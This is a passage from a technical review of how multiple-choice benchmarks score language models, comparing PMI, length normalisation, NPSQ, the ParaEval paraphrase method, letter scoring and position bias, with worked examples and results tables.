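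PMI can fail even with perfect probability estimates. To see why, write $s_x$ for the listed wording's share of its equivalence class after the question, and $s_d$ for its share after the domain premise. Then:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\ell) = \log \frac{P(G_\ell \mid x)}{P(G_\ell \mid d)} + \log \frac{s_x}{s_d}$$

If "whirlpool bath" is as rare a way of saying "bath" with the question as without it, the two shares are equal and the last term is zero. PMI is attractive because it then removes the effect of the listed wording entirely. But this leaves the factor by which the question raised the answer's probability, not the probability itself, and an answer that was already likely can't rise by much.

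Suppose the question is what plants mainly take in through their roots, and the options include "water" and "potassium chloride". The model gives "water" a probability of 0.05 after the domain premise and 0.40 after the question, an increase by a factor of 8. It gives "potassium chloride" 0.00001 and then 0.004, a factor of 400. PMI therefore selects "potassium chloride", although "water" is 100 times as probable after the question. Water is the answer to many science questions, so its probability is already relatively high after the domain premise, which lowers its PMI score.

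Something like this may have happened on ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues read through the questions and found many stock answers, such as clouds forming when ocean water evaporates and condenses. They suspect that the right answers tend to be phrases that are likely whatever the question, which would explain why plain scoring did best there.

Their explanation for HellaSwag is different. An early language model wrote the wrong endings, many of which are strange in themselves, so a model can often find the right ending without checking how well it fits the passage. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this more directly by removing the passage and scoring the endings alone. About 68% of predictions stayed the same, and all ten models tested, which varied in size, answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the passage.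 PMI subtracts the score of the ending alone, which carries this information. This lowers accuracy, but it may be an advantage when testing whether the model understood the passage.

Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend this kind of correction for base models that don't see the answer options, but not for instruction-tuned models that do.

### Length as a stand-in for rarity

Holtzman and colleagues offer a reason why dividing by length works. Tokenisers tend to build vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common. If each token had roughly the same probability out of context, a string's length would be a rough measure of its rarity, and dividing by length would have a similar effect to PMI.

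Dividing by the number of tokens is only a rough correction. In the invented example, "coffee cup" and "whirlpool bath" both have two tokens, yet after the domain premise the first is about 120 times as likely as the second. Both scores are divided by two, so "coffee cup" still scores higher. Dividing by tokens also ignores that tokens get easier to predict as a string goes on. The first words of an ending could be almost anything, while its last words often follow from the earlier ones, so a long option can have a high average just because more of its tokens come late.

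Chizhov and colleagues found this pattern on HellaSwag. The total log-likelihood of an option falls with length, but the averages per token and per byte both rise. Dividing by length therefore replaced a bias towards short endings with one towards long endings. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, scored 72% under per-token scoring when the right ending was the longest option and 59% when it wasn't. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. People wrote the right endings and a weak model wrote the others, which were often shorter, so long right endings may also be easier to recognise for other reasons. Still, option lengths vary enough to matter, since in half of the questions the shortest option is more than 17% shorter than the longest.

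*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) reports the same overcorrection across several benchmarks. It proposes a method called Bayesian accuracy, which replaces division by length with an explicit prior, an assumption about how likely answers of each length are, and computes the probability of each option given that assumption. The method needs no extra runs of the model, and it showed less length bias than either plain or length-normalised scoring. But it corrects for length, so it offers no obvious help when two options are equally long and one uses rarer wording.

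A correction does not always favor the options its formula suggests. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Both PMI and a form of length division improved accuracy when the right option was shorter and reduced it when the right option was longer, although dividing by length would normally be expected to do the reverse. The average gain over the two groups was small or negative.

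### Recent corrections

*RBCorr* (2026) updates contextual calibration. It averages the model's log-probability for each response, such as "Yes" or "No", over a set of real questions instead of using a placeholder. If each response is correct equally often, an unbiased model should have equal averages, so any difference is a bias to subtract. This works only when the same few responses recur, because there is nothing to average for an option like "whirlpool bath" that appears once.

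To help developers track a model during training, Qian and colleagues compared plain, per-character and PMI scoring on 26 models with 2 billion parameters. They matched pairs of test setups that differed in one choice and counted how often each choice did better. Per-character scoring did best overall, but won only 55% of its comparisons. PMI was the best at separating models from chance, with a 66% win rate, but its scores were the least likely to rise steadily during training (18%). On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, PMI's win rate at separating models from chance fell to 17%. Three models is a small sample, and Qian and colleagues call the differences with scale suggestive, but a scoring rule that suits a small trial model may be a poor choice for the full-sized one.

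*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) addresses a different problem, that models often choose an option for reasons unrelated to the question. It takes the two highest-scoring options and measures how much of the gap between their scores is present without the question and how much the question adds. With answer-string scoring, the options themselves contributed more than the question in roughly 50% to 60% of cases, and dividing by length did not reduce this share. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B was right on about 59% of the questions where its choice came mainly from the question, and on about 32% of the others.

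Their remedy is Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ). It takes the gain that PMI measures and divides it by the largest gain the option could have had. With $d$ now standing for the prompt without its question:

$$\mathrm{NPSQ}(\ell) = \frac{\log P(\ell \mid x) - \log P(\ell \mid d)}{-\log P(\ell \mid d)} = 1 - \frac{\log P(\ell \mid x)}{\log P(\ell \mid d)}$$

The score is 0 if the question makes no difference and 1 if it makes the option certain. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) had already compared scoring rules including a "surprisal reduction factor", which seems closely related.

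Cho and colleagues tested NPSQ by replacing one wrong option with an absurd one. Under plain scoring, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Hello, everyone." as the ending to 93% of HellaSwag passages. Under per-token scoring, a three-sentence greeting scored highest on 41% of ARC-Challenge questions. Under NPSQ, each greeting scored highest less than 0.2% of the time. This is strong evidence against plain and per-token scoring, but weaker evidence for NPSQ. The comparison did not include PMI, which also subtracts an option's score without the question, so the test can't show whether NPSQ's extra division helps.

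The invented examples suggest that the division helps only sometimes. In the question about roots, "water" gets an NPSQ of 0.69 and "potassium chloride" gets 0.52, so NPSQ ranks the right answer first where PMI did not. In the bath question, using the log-likelihoods after "? the answer is:", "puddle" gets 0.47 and "whirlpool bath" gets 0.38, so NPSQ ranks the wrong answer first where PMI was right. A right answer fares better under PMI if its wording is rare, and under NPSQ if its wording is common everywhere. An evaluator with only one wording per option can't reliably tell which case a question belongs to.

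## Scoring several wordings of every answer

An evaluator who needs more wordings can write them. Janeiro and colleagues propose a method called ParaEval, in which the evaluator scores several paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and gives each option the score of its most probable paraphrase. Checking whether this makes a benchmark more accurate is hard, because nobody knows what a model would have scored if wording had no effect. Janeiro and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models that should know the same things, so any difference between the two models' scores should be measurement error.

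### Two models trained on the same content

Janeiro and colleagues trained an English model on DCLM-EDU, a collection of English web pages chosen for their educational content, and a Spanish model on a translation of the same pages. They did this at sizes of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, translated the pages. They tested each model in its own language. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the tests from English, except for MMLU, which already had a Spanish version.

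The Spanish model was trained on the same facts as the English one, so missing facts shouldn't explain a lower score. A tokeniser designed mostly for English might, because it splits Spanish into more tokens, which tends to lower the log-likelihood of Spanish answers. But Janeiro and colleagues trained a separate tokeniser for each language, and both average about five characters per token.

These controls made more difference than answer wording did. On length-normalised scores, the 1-billion-parameter Spanish model was 14.3 points behind the English model on ARC-Easy when it learned from ordinary Spanish web pages and used the tokeniser of Meta's Llama models. A Spanish tokeniser reduced this gap to 11.8 points, and training on the translated text reduced it to 5.9. The table shows the English model's lead, in points, as Janeiro and colleagues changed the test conditions.

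| Test conditions | Plain scoring | Length-normalised scoring |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples, "Question" and "Answer" in English | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| No solved examples, "Pregunta" and "Respuesta" for the Spanish model | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Five solved examples, own-language prompt | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| The same, with ParaEval | −0.3 | 2.5 |

Under plain log-likelihood scoring, adding solved examples closed about as much of the gap as rewording the answers did. Under length-normalised scoring, the examples didn't help, and ParaEval left a gap of 2.5 points. Janeiro and colleagues report that PMI scoring doesn't close the gaps either. So the near-equal scores in their main results depend on using both paraphrasing and plain log-likelihood scoring.

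The choice of scoring rule can reverse the direction of a result. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after compressing its weights to 4 bits, using 2,000 questions that require choosing a correct answer over a made-up one. Compression raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they averaged each option's log-likelihood over its tokens, and by an insignificant 0.8 points when they used the plain sum. It lowered accuracy by 13.6 points when they scored the option letters.

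### Choosing the best of six wordings

ParaEval works as follows:

1. A language model writes paraphrases of every option, so that each has up to six wordings. Janeiro and colleagues used Claude for the main results, and GPT and Gemini as checks.
2. The evaluator removes overlapping wordings, since a string that fits two options can't count as evidence for either.
3. The evaluated model assigns a log-likelihood to each remaining wording after the same question.
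4. Each option receives the highest log-likelihood among its wordings.
5. The option with the highest score is the model's answer.

If $V_\ell$ is the set of wordings for option $\ell$, its score is:

$$\mathrm{ParaEval}(\ell) = \max_{v \in V_\ell} \log P(v \mid x)$$

This is meant to reduce the loss from listing an answer in an unfamiliar wording, but it doesn't correct for probability that the model splits among several good wordings.

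Scoring several wordings of every answer can change a model's choice from wrong to right or from right to wrong, as two of the ARC-Easy questions discussed earlier show. Both appear here with all their options and the log-likelihoods from the 1-billion-parameter English model.

| Question | Listed wording | Score | Best wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological relationships | **parasite-host** (right) | −4.2 | parasitism | −0.5 |
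| | mutualism | −3.6 | unchanged | −3.6 |
| | commensalism | −4.2 | unchanged | −4.2 |
| | predator-prey | −5.2 | unchanged | −5.2 |
| Speed at depth | **They slow down** (right) | −9.9 | Their speed decreases | −8.2 |
| | They speed up | −12.5 | Their speed increases | −8.1 |
| | They decrease in size | −11.6 | They get smaller | −9.2 |
| | They decrease in number | −13.6 | unchanged | −13.6 |

In the ecology question, paraphrasing helped only the right answer, which went from 0.6 behind "mutualism" to 3.1 ahead of it. In the speed question, the right answer gained 1.7, but "They speed up" gained 4.4 and finished 0.1 ahead. ParaEval marks the model's answer to that question wrong, regardless of the size of the lead.

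Reversals like these were common. In English, 102 answers became right and 149 became wrong, together about a tenth of ARC-Easy. The score fell by 1.9 points because the wrong options gained slightly more from rewording than the right ones, 1.79 against 1.50 on average. In Spanish, 126 answers became right and 124 became wrong, so the score barely changed despite the 250 reversals.

Taking the maximum could favour options that are easy to shorten, because a shorter string has fewer tokens to lower its log-likelihood. Janeiro and colleagues argue that this isn't the main effect. ParaEval picks the shortest option on 33.8% of the English questions, the same as plain scoring, and a rule of always picking the shortest would score only about 25%. Less reassuringly, when an English answer went from right to wrong, the winning wrong option was shorter than the right answer's best wording in 74.5%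 of cases.

Some paraphrases also change what a question tests. For a question about identifying a mineral, the right option is "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", which the model gives a score of −28.9. The paraphrase "Streak test" gets −10.6, higher than the wrong option "Weigh the mineral" at −11.6. "Streak test" names the same procedure as the right option, but a model could choose it because the phrase often appears near the word "mineral", without knowing what the test involves.

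### The gaps before and after

The English models' lead was smaller under ParaEval than under plain scoring on all four multiple-choice tests at every model size. Each table cell gives the lead under plain scoring first, then the lead under ParaEval. The figures for the smallest models are averages of three training runs.

| Test | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.68 → 0.49 | 3.80 → 0.52 | 3.40 → 0.40 |
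| ARC-Easy | 2.30 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.04 | 0.08 → 0.04 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.14 → 0.03 | 1.88 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | 0.82 → −0.16 | 1.30 → 0.30 | 1.60 → 0.50 |

MMLU is the clearest case. It had the largest gaps at every model size, and they fell to about half a point or less whether Claude, GPT or Gemini wrote the paraphrases. The HellaSwag results are much less convincing. Janeiro and colleagues say that their results don't depend on which model writes the paraphrases, but the HellaSwag gap at 8 billion parameters fell only from 1.6 points to 1.4 with GPT's paraphrases and to 1.5 with Gemini's.

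ParaEval reduced the difference between languages while leaving the difference between small and large models intact. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised the English HellaSwag score by 10.2 points under plain scoring and 10.3 under ParaEval. The gain on MMLU was 7.7 points under both methods, and the gain on ARC-Challenge was 15.8 points under plain scoring and 16.9 under ParaEval. So ParaEval doesn't seem to have shrunk the language gap by making every score noisier, which would have hidden real differences too.

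Adding more wordings reduced the gap further. Janeiro and colleagues pooled the paraphrases from all three models and sampled from them at random. On ARC-Easy, the smallest models' gap fell from 2.3 points with one wording per option to 0.5 with thirteen. On ARC-Challenge, the gap at 8 billion parameters reversed, so it isn't obvious how many wordings an evaluator should use.

Written answers also suggest that the paired models know about the same amount. When Janeiro and colleagues had the models write answers to ARC-Easy questions instead of scoring fixed options, the two scores were 33.1% and 33.2%. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two tests of factual questions, they marked written answers by exact match against a lengthened list of accepted answers. *What's in a Name?* (2021) describes an earlier version of this method, which took alternative names from a database so that "Joe Robbie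 Stadium" would count when the answer key had "Sun Life Stadium".

For the smallest models, the gap on Natural Questions fell from 2.22 points to 0.03. At 8 billion parameters, the Spanish model was already 0.58 points ahead, and its lead grew to 0.80. The TriviaQA gap narrowed from 6.12 points to 4.36 at the smallest size and from 6.12 to 2.20 at the largest. Janeiro and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to acceptable answers still missing from the list, and the gaps did fall below 2 points when language models graded the answers. The corrected tests also added five solved examples to the prompt, so the gains on both tests came partly from those examples and not only from accepting more wordings.

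### Whether the paired models know the same things

All of this assumes the translation preserved what the English model could learn from the original. Three language models rated a sample of 500 translated documents, with average scores out of 5 of 4.5 for meaning, 4.3 for fluency and 4.4 for completeness. These are good ratings, but even a small loss over tens of billions of tokens could leave out many facts.

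Translated text may also be worse training material in general. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on text machine-translated into English from 24 languages. None of them predicted native English as well as a model trained on native text. With a gigabyte of training data, the model trained on native text had a perplexity of 15.25 on web pages (lower is better), and the best model trained on translated text had 20.96.

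*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) reports that models trained only on machine-rephrased English scored 1.8 to 5.5 points lower, averaged over seven benchmarks, than a model trained on the original text. The benchmarks included ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by likelihood, so part of that loss could be an effect of wording. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained on translations get better at predicting native text as they grow from 124 to 774 million parameters, so they learn more than a translator's habits.

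The way a test is translated can also affect scores. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language. On Belebele, a reading test, they averaged 94.1% on the human translations, 97.7% on the machine translations and 98.8% in English. If this also holds for the tests that Claude translated, the Spanish models had easier questions than a human translator would have given them, and the original gaps were too small. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), however, reports that fixing faulty translations and evaluation details in a set of school mathematics problems made the gap between English and some other languages disappear, especially for large models.

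Janeiro and colleagues ran an English-only control to avoid using translated tests. They translated the Spanish training text back into English, trained another 1-billion-parameter model on it, and evaluated both this model and the ordinary English one on the same original English tests.

| Test | Ordinary model | Back-translated model | Ordinary, ParaEval | Back-translated, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
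| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| HellaSwag | 44.5 | 40.1 | 41.5 | 42.7 |

One ARC-Easy question shows how much the training text can affect the likelihood of a single string. The right answer, "getting a vaccination", had a log-likelihood of −7.6 for the ordinary model and −16.2 for the back-translated one, a drop in probability of about 5,000 times. The word "vaccination" alone had log-likelihoods of −4.5 and −1.6, respectively. Both models got the question wrong with the original wording and right with the shorter one, so the back-translated model had learned the connection but gave little probability to the benchmark's phrase.

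On HellaSwag, ParaEval moved the back-translated model from 4.4 points behind to 1.2 points ahead. This result is stranger, because translating a text twice can hardly have added knowledge. With GPT's paraphrases the model was also ahead, by 0.8 points, but with Gemini's it was 0.6 points behind. ParaEval can therefore introduce an error of about one point.

One possible reason is that language models wrote both the paraphrases and the translated training text. If the two share habits of phrasing, ParaEval would favour models trained on machine-written text, and the gaps would have closed partly because a new bias offset an old one. Janeiro and colleagues didn't test paraphrases written by people, which would be the natural way to check this.

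A reverse control back-translated the tests instead of the training text. Under length-normalised scoring, the ordinary English models lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag at 1 billion parameters, 2.4 at 3 billion and 3.7 at 8 billion. Losses on ARC-Easy were at most 1.3 points. Back-translation can damage a question as well as reword it, but there is no sign in these results that larger models are less affected.

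Wording is the most likely cause of most of the remaining gap, especially on MMLU and ARC. The experiment is not enough to support the claim that the models had identical knowledge.

### The maximum, the average and the sum

An evaluator with several log-likelihoods for each option could combine them differently. Janeiro and colleagues compared the maximum with the average and with log-sum-exp, which turns the log-likelihoods back into probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm of the total:

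$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in V_\ell} \log P(v \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{log-sum-exp: } \log \sum_{v \in V_\ell} P(v \mid x)$$

Here $k$ is the number of wordings. Log-sum-exp approximates the total probability of every wording that means the same thing, which Wiegreffe and colleagues would use for a prediction free of competition between wordings.

Averaging penalises an answer for every bad paraphrase. If "parasite-host" (−4.2) and "parasitism" (−0.5) were the only two wordings of an answer, the maximum would be −0.5, the average −2.35 and log-sum-exp −0.48. If the paraphrasing model then added a clumsy third wording with a log-likelihood of −15, the maximum and log-sum-exp would barely change, but the average would drop to −6.6, below the −3.6 for "mutualism".

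The table gives the English and Spanish accuracies on ARC (Easy for the smallest models, Challenge for the others).

| Parameters | Maximum | Average | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.5 / 70.2 | 67.2 / 62.4 | 71.2 / 70.6 |
| 3 billion | 48.3 / 47.8 | 45.4 / 39.4 | 48.9 / 47.5 |
| 8 billion | 56.7 / 56.2 | 52.3 / 48.2 | 57.3 / 56.2 |

Averaging across wordings made the gaps between English and Spanish larger than with the original wordings. Using the best wording and adding up all the wordings gave similar scores, which is evidence that unfamiliar wording matters more here than the division of probability among wordings. For the largest English model, switching from the original wording to the best one raised accuracy by 2.3 points, and adding up all the wordings raised it by another 0.6. For the largest Spanish model, the best wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points, and adding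 up all the wordings made almost no further difference.

Part of this similarity follows from the arithmetic, however. The sum of six probabilities is at most six times the largest, so log-sum-exp can exceed the maximum by at most log 6, or about 1.79. Using it instead of the maximum can change an answer only if the top two options' scores are closer than that, and usually they must be much closer, because one wording tends to have most of the probability.

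A better test of division would sample many answers from the model itself. *A Semantic-based Method for Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering* (Niu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) did something close to this with GPT-2. It sampled 500 answers to each question and scored each option by how similar in meaning the samples were to it. On four tests, accuracy was 1.5 to 19 points higher than with per-token scoring. This might mean that division matters more than the ParaEval results suggest, but a second language model judged the similarity, and its knowledge may account for some of the gain.

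Janeiro and colleagues prefer the maximum because it leaves the smallest gaps overall. That is reasonable if the true gap is zero, the assumption behind the whole experiment. Log-sum-exp gave slightly higher English accuracy on ARC than the maximum at every size, and it is closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

### Rewording only the right answer

Janeiro and colleagues also tried adding paraphrases only for the right answer, leaving each wrong option with its original wording. With Claude's paraphrases, this raised ARC scores by about 8 to 14 points. Much of the rise comes from giving the right answer more chances to rank first, so the higher score doesn't simply show what the model knows once bad phrasing is corrected.

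Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and its scores for all the strings are interchangeable, so that any string is as likely as any other to come first. With one wording per option, the right answer wins one time in four. With six wordings for the right answer and one for each of the three wrong options, there are nine strings and six of them count as correct:

$$\frac{6}{6 + 3} \approx 67\%$$

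If the right answer has six wordings and each of the three wrong answers has one, a model that knows nothing would pick the right answer 6 times in 9, which raises chance from 25% to 67%. The true figure should be lower, because real paraphrases of one answer tend to have similar scores and so are not six independent tries. If every option has six wordings, chance returns to 6 in 24, or 25%. Ordinary ParaEval can also become unbalanced if some options end up with fewer wordings than others. With six for the right answer and four for each wrong one, chance would be 6 in 18, or 33%.

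The MMLU results look very much like an effect of extra tries. One-sided rewording raised the 1-billion-parameter English model from 33.3% to 62.5% with Claude's paraphrases, and to 70.5% with Gemini's. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 53.1% to 66.0% with Claude's paraphrases, which cut its lead over the small model from about 20 points to 3.5. The one-sided score was therefore much less useful for distinguishing a strong model from a weak one.

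Niu and colleagues effectively ran the opposite experiment. They used a program to search for damaging synonyms, but only for right answers that a scoring method had already chosen. On COPA, the accuracy of per-token scoring with GPT-2 fell from 73.6% to 4.6%, and that of a PMI-like score fell from 74.6% to 16.2%. The accuracy of their own method, which scores meanings, fell from 79.4% to 59.0%. This is independent evidence that answer wording can decide a prediction. However, because the program kept trying synonyms until the right answer lost, the low scores exaggerate ignorance in the same way that one-sided rewording exaggerates knowledge.

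### Larger models, checks and cost

No independent group seems to have repeated the ParaEval experiments. Janeiro and colleagues also applied the method to four open models from other developers: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Nemotron-3 120B and GPT-OSS 120B. The gap between English and Spanish narrowed in all 15 comparisons, but by much less than for the matched models. They report that the gaps on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag fell by 14 to 32%. On MMLU and ARC-Easy, the reductions ranged from 7% (GPT-OSS on MMLU) to 82% (Nemotron on ARC-Easy). On ARC-Challenge, GPT-OSS scored 12.2 points higher in English than in Spanish under plain scoring and 9.9 points higher under ParaEval.

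Nobody matched the training text of these models across languages, so they may know more in English, and we can't say how large the gap should be. The results do show that wording still affects the scores of models this size. A larger pool of paraphrases also closed more of the gap on ARC-Challenge, from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron.

The human check of the paraphrases was small. For each language, two of the researchers read 20 randomly chosen paraphrases and judged whether each kept its meaning and still answered the question. Both accepted all 20 in Spanish and 19 in English. The rejected paraphrase answered a question that asked for two terms used to describe weather, but it had turned the terms into a long clause. A four-option question can have about 20 new wordings, so at an error rate of one in 20, it would have about one faulty paraphrase on average.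 Under the maximum rule, a single faulty wording can change the answer, but only if it scores highest.

ParaEval needs no retraining and roughly triples the number of tokens to process. On eight GPUs, evaluation time rose from 25 to 36 seconds for the smallest models and from 23 to 55 seconds for the largest, with software that reprocessed the prompt for every option. Someone also has to generate the paraphrases, but only once for each benchmark. Since the method relies on log-likelihoods, an outsider can't use it on a closed model that returns only text.

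Scoring several wordings of every answer also leaves the question's wording unchanged. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) describes the reverse, where one model rewrites the question while the answer options stay the same. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that calling something by another name, such as "NYT" for "The New York Times", can change whether even a strong model answers correctly. Differences in spelling mattered less than abbreviations and alternative names. A model could therefore fail a question under all six wordings of the answer but pass if the evaluator reworded the question.

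## Listing the options and scoring a letter

An evaluator can list the allowed wordings in the prompt and score only their letters, which avoids having to guess which wording a model is most likely to use. A model that would answer with a bath no longer splits its probability between "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath", because both correspond to the letter B. The letter also has variants, such as "(B)" or "The answer is B", and the model might write out the option instead, but one solved example in the prompt usually makes these responses rare.

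### Six models in three formats

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this in early 2023 on six models that are now long out of date. Meta's OPT 30B and OpenAI's curie and davinci were base models. Google's FLAN-T5 XXL and OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 had further training to follow instructions.

Each model answered questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA in three prompt formats: the question alone, the question with a plain list of options, and the question with a lettered list. The researchers scored the letters in the lettered format and the full text of each option in the other two. They ran every format with zero, one, two, four and eight solved examples.

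The table shows MMLU accuracy with eight examples. The number in brackets is the average PMA, the total probability the model assigns to the strings being scored. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Question only | Plain list | Lettered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 35.3 (5.9) | 30.7 (76.7) | 25.9 (99.0) |
| curie | 36.3 (5.2) | 31.7 (75.7) | 27.1 (99.5) |
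| davinci | 41.0 (8.0) | 40.3 (87.0) | 44.1 (99.7) |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 40.9 (7.7) | 40.1 (88.7) | 42.8 (99.2) |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.9 (4.8) | 53.7 (94.5) | 55.8 (99.4) |
| text-davinci-003 | 52.1 (12.4) | 67.8 (97.8) | 67.4 (99.8) |

Scoring letters brought PMA to about 99% or more for every model, but it also lowered the accuracy of OPT 30B and curie almost to chance. Competition between wordings can't explain these low scores. With letters, the probability outside the options was smaller than the gap between the top two options on 89% of OPT's questions and 94% of curie's, too small to have changed those answers.

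A high PMA isn't always enough for that guarantee. With no solved examples, curie gave the four letters about 70% of its probability, but the condition held for none of the MMLU questions because the top two letters were too close in probability. With one solved example, it held for 79% of the questions.

For each model, Wiegreffe and colleagues also checked whether prompts with higher PMA had higher accuracy. On MMLU, the rank correlation between PMA and accuracy was −0.84 for both curie and OPT 30B, 0.98 for text-davinci-003 and 1.00 for FLAN-T5. For the two davinci models, it was about 0.5 on MMLU but about −0.6 on CommonsenseQA. An evaluator can therefore use PMA to check whether competition could have mattered, but not to choose the best format.

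PMI scoring improved accuracy in almost every case when the prompt left out the answer options, but usually reduced it for the strongest models when the prompt included them. For text-davinci-003 with eight MMLU examples in the prompt, PMI scoring raised accuracy from 52.1% to 57.2% when the prompt gave only the question, and lowered it from 67.8% to 55.0% when the prompt included a plain list of the options.

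The wording term in the earlier PMI formula, $\log(s_x/s_d)$, suggests a reason. When the prompt lists the options, each listed wording's share of its answer's probability, $s_x$, is close to 1. The neutral prompt has no list, so each wording's share under it, $s_d$, is smallest for the rarest wordings, and dividing by it raises those options' scores the most. PMI then adds a bias towards unusual phrasing when little bias was left to remove. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt that listed the options, which should keep both shares close to 1, and it did even worse.

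### Linking letters to answers

Scoring letters requires an extra step. The model has to choose an answer, find it in the list, and put its probability on the letter next to it. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes failures at this step as symbol binding errors, where the model chooses the right answer but can't connect it to the right label.

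The weaker base models from 2023 give a rough idea of the size of this error. On CommonsenseQA with eight examples, OPT 30B scored 64.0% with the question alone, 35.4% with a plain list and 20.8% with letters, where chance is 20%. Curie scored 62.3%, 40.1% and 21.2%. Replacing the plain list with a lettered one therefore lowered OPT's score by 15 points and curie's by 19, and the drops might have been larger if the lettered scores had not been so close to chance.

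But the plain list had already lowered their scores by 29 and 22 points, even though it has no letters to link to answers. So for these models, symbol binding was only part of the problem with the exam format. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the question-only prompt may have worked best because it is closest to the text prediction that base models learn. Stronger models had much less trouble with the letters. On the same test, switching from the plain list to the lettered one lowered davinci's score by 3.6 points and text-davinci-003's by only 0.2.

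### Preferring a letter or a position

A model may also assign more probability to a particular letter or place in the list, regardless of the option's content. Suppose a letter's log-probability is $u_i + b_j$ plus a constant that is the same for all four letters, where $u_i$ is how well the option fits the question and $b_j$ is a fixed bias toward the letter.

Suppose listing an option as A raises its score by 1.0, and the right answer would otherwise score 0.6 higher than the closest wrong option. If the other two options score much lower, the model answers correctly unless the closest wrong option is listed as A, which puts that option 0.4 ahead of the right answer. With the options in random order, this happens a quarter of the time.

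An evaluator can remove a fixed preference by running the question in four orders, so that each option appears once in each position, and averaging the results:

$$\frac{1}{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} (u_i + b_j) = u_i + \bar{b}$$

The average preference $\bar{b}$ is the same for every option, so only the fit affects the ranking. This takes four times as much computation and works only to the extent that the preference doesn't change from question to question.

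The PMI results for lettered prompts show how much a fixed letter preference can lower accuracy. The neutral string was just "Answer:", so PMI subtracted the same four numbers on every question, which is equivalent to giving the model a new preference among the letters. On MMLU with eight examples, this lowered davinci from 44.1% to 30.0% and text-davinci-003 from 67.4% to 53.2%, a loss of about 14 points each. On OpenbookQA, text-davinci-003 lost only one point. These drops come from a preference that the scoring rule added, so they don't measure the models' original preferences.

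If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% no matter which letter it prefers. Letter preference therefore mainly distorts the scores of models that know something. In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues check for such problems by shuffling the options, replacing the labels, and converting questions to a true/false format. All three changes leave the required knowledge the same, so a model that has it should answer every version correctly.

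### Answering without the question

Listing the options can also let the model pick the right one without understanding the question. The right answers in a test may differ from the wrong ones in style or origin, and a model can use these differences. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed their six models only the options from MMLU, accuracy averaged about 30%, or 5 points above guessing. Balepur and colleagues report that HellaSwag has the highest known accuracy from options alone.

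This doesn't mean that shortcuts add 5 points to every MMLU score, since they only help on questions that a model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions, and guesses the rest with a success rate of $g$. Its expected score is:

$$k + (1 - k)\,g$$

If the model knows 60% of the answers, raising $g$ from 25% to 30% raises its score from 70% to 72%. If it knows 90%, the gain is only half a point. So shortcuts of this size would inflate a weak model's score more than a strong one's.

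A more direct test is to write pairs of questions with the same options but different right answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that looks only at the options can't get both right. Balepur and Rudinger used pairs like this on commonsense questions in 2024 and found that none of their models relied on shortcuts to rank highly, according to Balepur and colleagues.

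*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, gives more reason to think that accuracy from options alone overstates the problem. Ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Cohere families had similar or mixed accuracy on questions with and without shortcuts. Bad question writing had a clearer effect. Accuracy was lower on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing, so a low score may partly reflect the quality of the test.

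### The first letter and the written reply

If the model is likely to begin its reply with "The correct answer is", the evaluator is comparing four letters that are all improbable first tokens. Even when the letters have nearly all the probability, the most probable one may not be the answer the model would give if it kept writing. For example, a reply might begin "A plant takes in carbon dioxide", where "A" is an article.

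Balepur and colleagues cite evidence that scoring a model by probability can give different results from having it write its answers to the same questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) also reports inconsistencies in multiple-choice evaluation. First-token scoring makes no sense for a model that reasons before it answers, because its first token is the start of the reasoning.

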